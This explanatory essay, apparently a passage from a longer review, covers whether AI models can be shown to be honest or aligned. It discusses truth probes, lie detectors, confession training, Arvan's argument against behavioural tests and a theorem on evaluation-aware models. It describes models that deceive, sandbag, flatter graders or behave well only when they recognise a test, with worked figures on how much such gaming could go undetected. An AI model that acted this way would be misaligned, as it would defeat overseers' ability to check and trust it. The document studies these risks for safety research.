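| Atoms | 900 bits | 1,000 bits | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for the honest reporter |
| Something unfamiliar | 1,200 bits | 1,000 bits | 2²⁰⁰ to 1 for the human simulator |

Nobody knows the real lengths. Language models learn from human writing, so they may use human concepts, which would keep the translation short. The concern is greater for a system that learns mostly from sensors or its own experiments.

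### Two proposed repairs

One repair is to add training scenes that fool people. A trusted person operates the vault, tampers with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and supplies the correct answer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong.

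Christiano and colleagues reply that training could instead produce a simulator of a more careful person, who checks all 100 flaws. This simulator would do as well as the honest reporter in training and fail only when the AI exploits something no person understands, such as an obscure fact about transistors. Moving the coin fixed CoinRun because the researchers knew where the coin was, but here people cannot label the scenes that would distinguish the two reporters.

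A second repair uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor may compute that a thief takes the diamond well before it computes the final footage. Unlike the honest reporter, the human simulator needs the footage, so developers could penalize reporters that rely on late calculations.

In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore finish before the honest reporter, in which case the penalty favours the wrong one.

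These arguments claim only that a failure is possible. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they find one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works for AI far more capable than people. They write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find". Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### Searching for truth by its consistency

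If human answers are the source of the trouble, it might help to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it reads a text. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each text a probability of being true. Write p⁺ for the probability it gives the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. The method, contrast-consistent search, minimizes

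[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes a probe that gives 50% to everything. Neither term uses the correct answer.

Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with correct labels. In the most encouraging result, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% after it was shown a series of wrongly answered questions, while the probe's accuracy did not fall.

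Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions has it. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to the rest. The quantity to minimize is then [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0 for the first group and [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0 for the second. This is the lowest possible score, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on which answers are correct. A second theorem shows that for any probe, perfect or not, and any way of sorting the questions, another probe sorts them that way and has the same score.

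Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems do not show that training will find such probes, or even that a simple probe can express them. In one of their experiments on what training does find, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

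In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another version, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's answer on new texts about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting parameters. Two simpler methods mostly still gave the right answer.

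The results about Alice's opinion matter more than those about the word "banana", because representing what different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. In the experiment where she stated it, a probe that checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would have given the same results.

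### Models with deliberate quirks

Probes trained on correct labels have done better. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. On Bob's addition problems, for instance, the models accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They note that a probe could fit Alice's prompts by tracking either the truth or the answer the model was about to give.

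The researchers measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks everything backwards. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When they trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would have scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87.

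This is evidence that a truthful signal can carry over from easy questions to hard ones, and even to contexts where the model's answers are wrong. The result depended on probing the middle layers, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled data.

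The test was easier than the vault problem in two ways. People knew the answers to the "hard" questions, and the models had learned the truth long before a little fine-tuning taught them Bob's mistakes. If training had rewarded models from the start for matching what people believe, the truth might be harder to extract from them.

### Truth probes and the cases that separate the hypotheses

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a game. A prompt gives a model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and the model earns reward for telling it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The rewarded answer is the opposite of the true digit with rivals but always matches it with allies, so training a probe on ally cases to find one is the same as training it to find the other.

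In a model that lied to rivals every time, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals when they read the final layer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable despite the first probes' low score. The ally-only probes had tracked the answer the game called for. They did better in two models that gave every rival the same digit, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

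The remedy required labelled examples of successful lies, which the vault's owners do not have. The digit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may only have detected a copy of it. Finding a fact that a model has inferred could be much harder.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested wider transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or ethical truth, worked well on the other four. They did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. That failure is the most like the human simulator, because the truth differs from what the person believes. A probe trained on all of these cases together worked on all of them, so there was a general signal that the narrower training had not picked out.

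Chatbot training seems to make this worse. In the original Llama-70B, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 in the chatbot version.

### Asking the model whether it lied

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. The lies came from open models in 12 settings, including chess puzzles that a model got wrong on purpose and explanations that left out the real reason for an answer. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking an untrained model. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no such training.

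Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. They add that the training may be less at fault, because a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, or a role may change what it believes, which would make the label "lie" wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?* (2026), found a similar problem in many of the models that earlier researchers had trained to lie. A post about the paper explains that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed that they believed the opposite of what they said, and found that detection carried over poorly to these too.

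Honesty training has had more success. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for confessing its violations in a separate report after a task. *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that models admitted to misbehaviour they had hidden in the main answer, and that most failed confessions came from confusion, not an attempt to mislead. But GPT-5 already confessed fairly well before the training, so it is hard to tell how much the training added to its honesty.

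Anthropic's study of 32 dishonest models, which the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* covered in November 2025, gives clearer evidence. Training on honest self-reports raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% in five settings outside the training data. In related experiments, such training had no effect when it covered only questions the model would have answered honestly anyway, because those examples cannot teach the model to choose honesty over its existing habit when the two conflict.

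*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make the model either honest or better at evading the detector, depending on details such as how many lies the detector catches.

### Two rivals instead of a count

The argument about the two reporters describes a specific bad reporter, one that says what a person would say, and gives two reasons why training might favor it. Training rewards this reporter when people make mistakes, and its complexity need not grow with the predictor's. The argument is stronger than one that counts possible goals because it does not depend on how many bad reporters exist. Evidence that networks avoid patternless functions does not rebut it, because saying what a person would say is a useful, orderly rule that works on new cases.

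The theorem about consistent probes is weaker because it shows only that bad probes exist. The experiments with Alice provide the evidence that training can find them.

None of this establishes how likely a reporter is to be a human simulator. In experiments so far, a model that gives false answers often still contains truthful signals, but a probe or detector trained on a narrow set of cases often picks up something other than those signals.

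The best evidence for the honest reporter would come from questions that people reliably get wrong but experimenters can answer. Researchers could train a reporter on labels from people who share a particular misconception, then see whether it repeats or corrects the misconception on new questions. Correcting it would be strong evidence, because the labels favour the human simulator. Researchers could repeat the test with larger models and less expert labellers. If the honest reporter depends on a translation that gets longer as models improve, its accuracy should fall as the gap between model and labeller widens. Mallen and colleagues found that probes instead recovered more of the truth from more capable models, but those models had at most 12 billion parameters and the probes learned from correct labels.

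## The claim that no test can show a model is aligned

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that developers who can't rely on a model's own reports can't rely on tests of its behaviour either. His Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) summarizes a proof he had published in the journal AI & Society. He concludes that alignment, by which he means guiding AI behaviour by human values, is "a fool's errand".

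### Arvan's argument

Arvan first argues that people can give a language model so many prompts, in so many situations, that the number of functions it might have learned is infinite for practical purposes. Tests cover a tiny share of those situations. They also leave out the most important one, in which a model has power over humanity. No model has ever had that power, so researchers can only simulate what would happen.

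Arvan then compares two functions a model might learn. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and to lie from then on. Everything anyone could observe before that date fits both functions. He infers that no research could have shown which one a model had learned, and that "we can never know" whether a model has a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves.

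The second function is a version of "grue", with truth and lies in place of green and blue. Any later date, or any other condition that no test has covered, would work as well. Strictly speaking, the number of such functions is finite. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each have 2^28,000,000,000,000 possible settings. Nobody could check them all, so the fact that the number is finite doesn't weaken the argument.

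Arvan has therefore proved an existence claim, which implies that no finite set of tests can establish alignment with the certainty of a mathematical proof. His other conclusions are much stronger. He writes that safety testing can "at best provide an illusion" of having solved the problem, and in the journal paper he concludes that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is. These are claims about how likely the functions are, and showing that functions fit the data doesn't establish their probabilities.

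Counting the functions does not give their probabilities. Arvan accepts that infinitely many aligned goals and infinitely many misaligned ones fit the test data. For example, even a model that has insulted every user so far might have learned to be rude until next June and kind afterwards. Calling one of these infinite sets larger requires a measure, which Carlsmith's strict counting argument also lacked.

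The argument also undermines Arvan's own evidence. His article opens with real misbehaviour, such as the threats that Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot made against a philosophy professor. These incidents are good evidence that training was imperfect only if past behaviour is evidence of what a model has learned. If it isn't, neither the threats nor a perfect test score is informative.

### Probabilities for infinitely many dates

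Suppose we give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that a model will always tell the truth, and divide the other 1/2 among the hypotheses that it will start lying on day 1, on day 2, and so on without end. Infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to infinity, so the days can't all have the same probability, and the probabilities have to shrink eventually.

For example, let day n have a weight of 1/(2n(n + 1)). These weights add up to exactly 1/2. After n days of truthful answers, the probability that the model will always tell the truth is

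(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This is 97% after 30 days and 99.7% after a year, although infinitely many of the lying hypotheses still fit the data. The figure would rise more slowly with other weights, but it approaches 100% for any weights that give lasting truthfulness some probability at the start. So unless we rule out lasting truthfulness from the beginning, misalignment of this kind can't stay vastly more probable regardless of the evidence. The calculation covers only a switch to lying on a particular date. Waiting doesn't test whether a condition such as gaining power would trigger lying, because that condition may never occur.

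Arvan's example date has passed, and no AI gained power over humanity that night. This doesn't refute him, because he never predicted that a model would change on that date, and he could replace it with a later one. A model that had learned the second function, as he worded it, would also still be telling the truth, because it never got the power. The uneventful night doesn't support him either, because his critics expected it as confidently as he did.

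### Bridges, medicines and people

Every inspection of a bridge so far is consistent with it collapsing on a set future date, just as every clinical trial of a medicine is consistent with it curing people until that date and poisoning them afterwards.

The same is true of people. Arvan's journal paper draws on a puzzle, originally about human beings, that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's work. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might have learned "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All of this person's past answers fit both addition and quus.

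People have good reason to drive over bridges, because engineers know how steel ages and have no reason to expect a bridge to fail on one particular date. Underdetermination applies to bridges too, so it isn't what makes AI more dangerous. The comparison doesn't show that AI is as safe as a bridge, because nobody understands large neural networks as well as engineers understand steel.

The objection also applies to Arvan's remedy. He recommends police, military and social practices that reward aligned behaviour and deter misaligned behaviour, as societies do with people. The evidence that deterrence works comes from a limited number of past cases, and the rule "respond to threats of punishment until a set date, then ignore them" fits all of them. Arvan could reasonably answer that deterrence only has to work well enough and that experience makes this likely, but a developer can give the same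 answer about tests.

### A theorem about tests that a model can recognise

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more careful version of the argument, about models that behave differently when a test seems to be under way.

An evaluation regime E is a finite test procedure, such as a benchmark or a series of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It fixes a finite set H_E of conversations that testers can observe. A hypothesis θ specifies how the model behaves in every possible conversation, including those outside H_E. The signal Z(E) is any information available to the model that is statistically related to the test, such as the wording of its instructions or the format of a question. A model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a signal. This doesn't require self-awareness. The indistinguishability set of θ contains every hypothesis under which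 each possible test result has the same probability as it does under θ.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The testers see the model's behaviour only in H_E.
2. Some of the hypotheses allow behaviour to depend on the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses agree throughout H_E and disagree somewhere outside it.

It concludes that no test within E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The proof writes out the probability of a conversation h as

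P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) × ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) × π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz,

where oᵢ is the tester's i-th message, aᵢ is the model's reply, hᵢ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point and z is the value of the signal. The hypothesis enters only through π_θ, the probability of each reply. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities for replies in every conversation that testers can see, the whole expression is the same for both.

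The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The proof does not use the second assumption, and the theorem applies equally well to a model that will start lying on a set date. The signal matters because it makes the third assumption believable for real models.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a 10 × 10 grid without touching lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails surround the bridge, but outside the tests they are present only half the time. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut elsewhere.

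| Agent | Failures in the tests | Failures outside the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids it when it sees dense guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

These rates come from 100,000 simulated runs of each agent in each setting. Another million runs with guardrails would not have distinguished the agents, but a few layouts without guardrails would have, just as moving the coin revealed what the agents in CoinRun had learned. Testing a language model is harder because testers don't know every cue the model might be using.

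Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Suppose the two are equally likely, write R for which one is happening, and let Z now stand for everything the model observes. The model can react to R only through Z, so its actions can't carry more information about R than its observations do. This gives

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of behaviour, and I(Z; R) is the information that the observations give about R. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin flip provides about 0.69 of them.

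If the observations reveal 0.02 nats, a behaviour can be at most 20 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. Making the tests a hundred times less recognisable, at 0.0002 nats, lowers this limit only to 2 points, so a model that never sabotaged its work in tests could still do so in one real task in fifty. More realistic tests therefore reduce the risk slowly, and they help least where real use offers something that no test can reproduce, which is Arvan's point about power over humanity.

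### What a passed test is worth

Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility result. If a system could represent only very simple policies, tests might identify which one it had. He considers passing a test necessary but insufficient evidence of alignment. He doesn't claim that good behaviour implies deception, that benchmarks are invalid or that testing is useless.

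Tests that cannot prove a model is aligned can still greatly raise the probability that it is. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their model is aligned, a 45% chance that it is misaligned in a way their tests would reveal, and a 5% chance that it is misaligned but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If the model passes, the second possibility is ruled out, and the probability of alignment rises to 50/55, or 91%. Passing more tests that the model recognises would not raise it further. If the starting probabilities were 50%, 25% and 25%, the probability of alignment would rise only to 67%.

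How strongly a passed test supports the claim that a model is aligned therefore depends on how likely the developers thought training was to produce a model that behaves well only in tests. The theorem doesn't provide that probability, since it assigns none to hypotheses.

### Recognising a test compared with waiting for a date

A language model can represent both the date and whether it is being tested. In the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, one trigger was a prompt that gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the models learned to respond to it. But the researchers had trained them to do so, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for changing its behaviour on some future date.

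One reason to doubt date rules is that they don't improve a model's performance in training and they use up some of its capacity. The extra bits needed to name the date are a weaker reason. They make each date rule less probable, but there are as many such rules as there are dates, so the two effects cancel out, as they did for deceptive goals in Hubinger's calculation about schemers.

A model can earn reward by recognising when and how someone is checking its work. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader than earlier ones did. A model that works out what the grader checks for and does it will behave well whenever a grader seems to be present, but it may behave differently when there is no sign of one. It doesn't need a separate rule for tests, because the change in behaviour follows from a strategy that was useful throughout training. Training could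 produce such a model in this way, though this doesn't show that it will.

Models also seem able to detect the signal, as GPT-5.5 did in the same project. Developers now discuss the problem in their safety documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

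Santos-Grueiro argues that a simplicity bias would not necessarily exclude models with a special condition for tests. He points to a small language model that he deliberately trained, using standard methods, to change its behaviour when a signal showed that a test was under way. This is good evidence that a network can easily learn such a condition when its training rewards it, but weak evidence about what happens when nobody sets out to teach it. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' poisoned networks didn't show that ordinary training finds bad solutions.

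The kinds of hidden misbehaviour also differ in what would expose them.

| What the model has learned | Waiting | More tests of the same kind | Tests that closely resemble real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest until a set date | rules out each date as it passes | no help | no help |
| Be honest when a test seems to be under way | helps only if someone checks real use | no help | could expose it |
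| Be honest until it has real power | no help until it has power | no help | could expose it only if the model believes it has power |

### Splitting two explanations with a second measurement

Two hypotheses that fit one kind of evidence equally well often make different predictions about another. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and discusses 90 of them in its written reasoning. Its developers then train it with a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, and on a similar set of tasks it discusses only 45 shortcuts.

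The model might be taking half as many shortcuts, or it might be taking just as many and writing about fewer of them. Both explanations predict the fall from 90 to 45 in the shortcuts it mentions, so counting those again can't show which is right. The explanations differ on how many shortcuts it takes without mentioning them. There should be about 5 if the model takes half as many shortcuts and mentions the same share as before, and about 55 if it takes just as many and only mentions fewer.

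A count of 30 would suggest a mixture of the two, with the model taking 75 shortcuts instead of 100 and mentioning 60% of them instead of 90%.

Countless other explanations would fit both counts, including some in which the model's habits change next year. The second count is still useful because it distinguishes between the explanations that anyone has reason to take seriously. To make that count, someone has to find shortcuts in what the model does, without relying on what it writes. This is possible when people can check the work, but much harder when they can't, as with the diamond in the vault.

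### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro suggests adding a model's internal activity to the evidence. Two models that give the same answers in every test can still compute them differently, and that difference would distinguish hypotheses that behaviour alone can't. He doesn't claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee anything. Arvan rejects the approach altogether. He writes that his proof shows Anthropic did not "map the mind" of a model when it isolated millions of concepts inside one, because all such evidence comes from a small fraction of the situations the model could encounter.

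But a neural network differs from an emerald in that developers have all of its parameters. Together with the program that runs them, these parameters determine the network's response to every input. If a network is going to lie after a certain date, something in its parameters must already make its answers depend on the date. However, nobody can work out what trillions of parameters would do in every case. Undecidability proofs raise a separate problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but that developers can still build particular systems that are provably aligned.

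Mechanistic interpretability tries to make the problem manageable by finding the algorithms inside a network. Researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour, then describe in human terms what it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested whether this leads to a single explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests used to match an algorithm to a network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

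Explanations of a model's internals are therefore underdetermined too, though this is often harmless. For example, two explanations fit a network that answers "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". One is that it checks for "at least one" and "not both". The other is that it checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". The explanations describe different steps but give the same answers for all four possible inputs, so a developer who only wants to predict the answers can use either. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position along these lines, in which an explanation only has to let people predict or control a network.

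*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general reason to expect more than one interpretation of a circuit. An interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so changing the level produces a different interpretation. At one extreme, the circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. The paper calls an interpretation faithful if its output stays within a set error of the circuit's output on the inputs of a particular task. The restriction to one task matters for safety because two interpretations could both be faithful on the task researchers studied and still make different predictions outside it.

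To address the worry about tests, researchers need to know whether the model's good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, which doesn't require a unique explanation of the whole model. They could look for the neurons that represent those signs, suppress those neurons and see whether the behaviour changes.

The result might depend on how researchers suppress the neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question of uniqueness from small networks to pre-trained language models from three families. Earlier work had found small groups of neurons that encode the intermediate step when a model answers a two-step question, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. The new study tests every subset of such a group to see how much of it is necessary and whether separate parts are each sufficient. In one experiment, setting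 the neurons' outputs to zero led to the opposite conclusion from replacing them with values from other inputs. A researcher who used only one of these methods to suppress the neurons that encode signs of a test could therefore wrongly conclude that the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on those signs.
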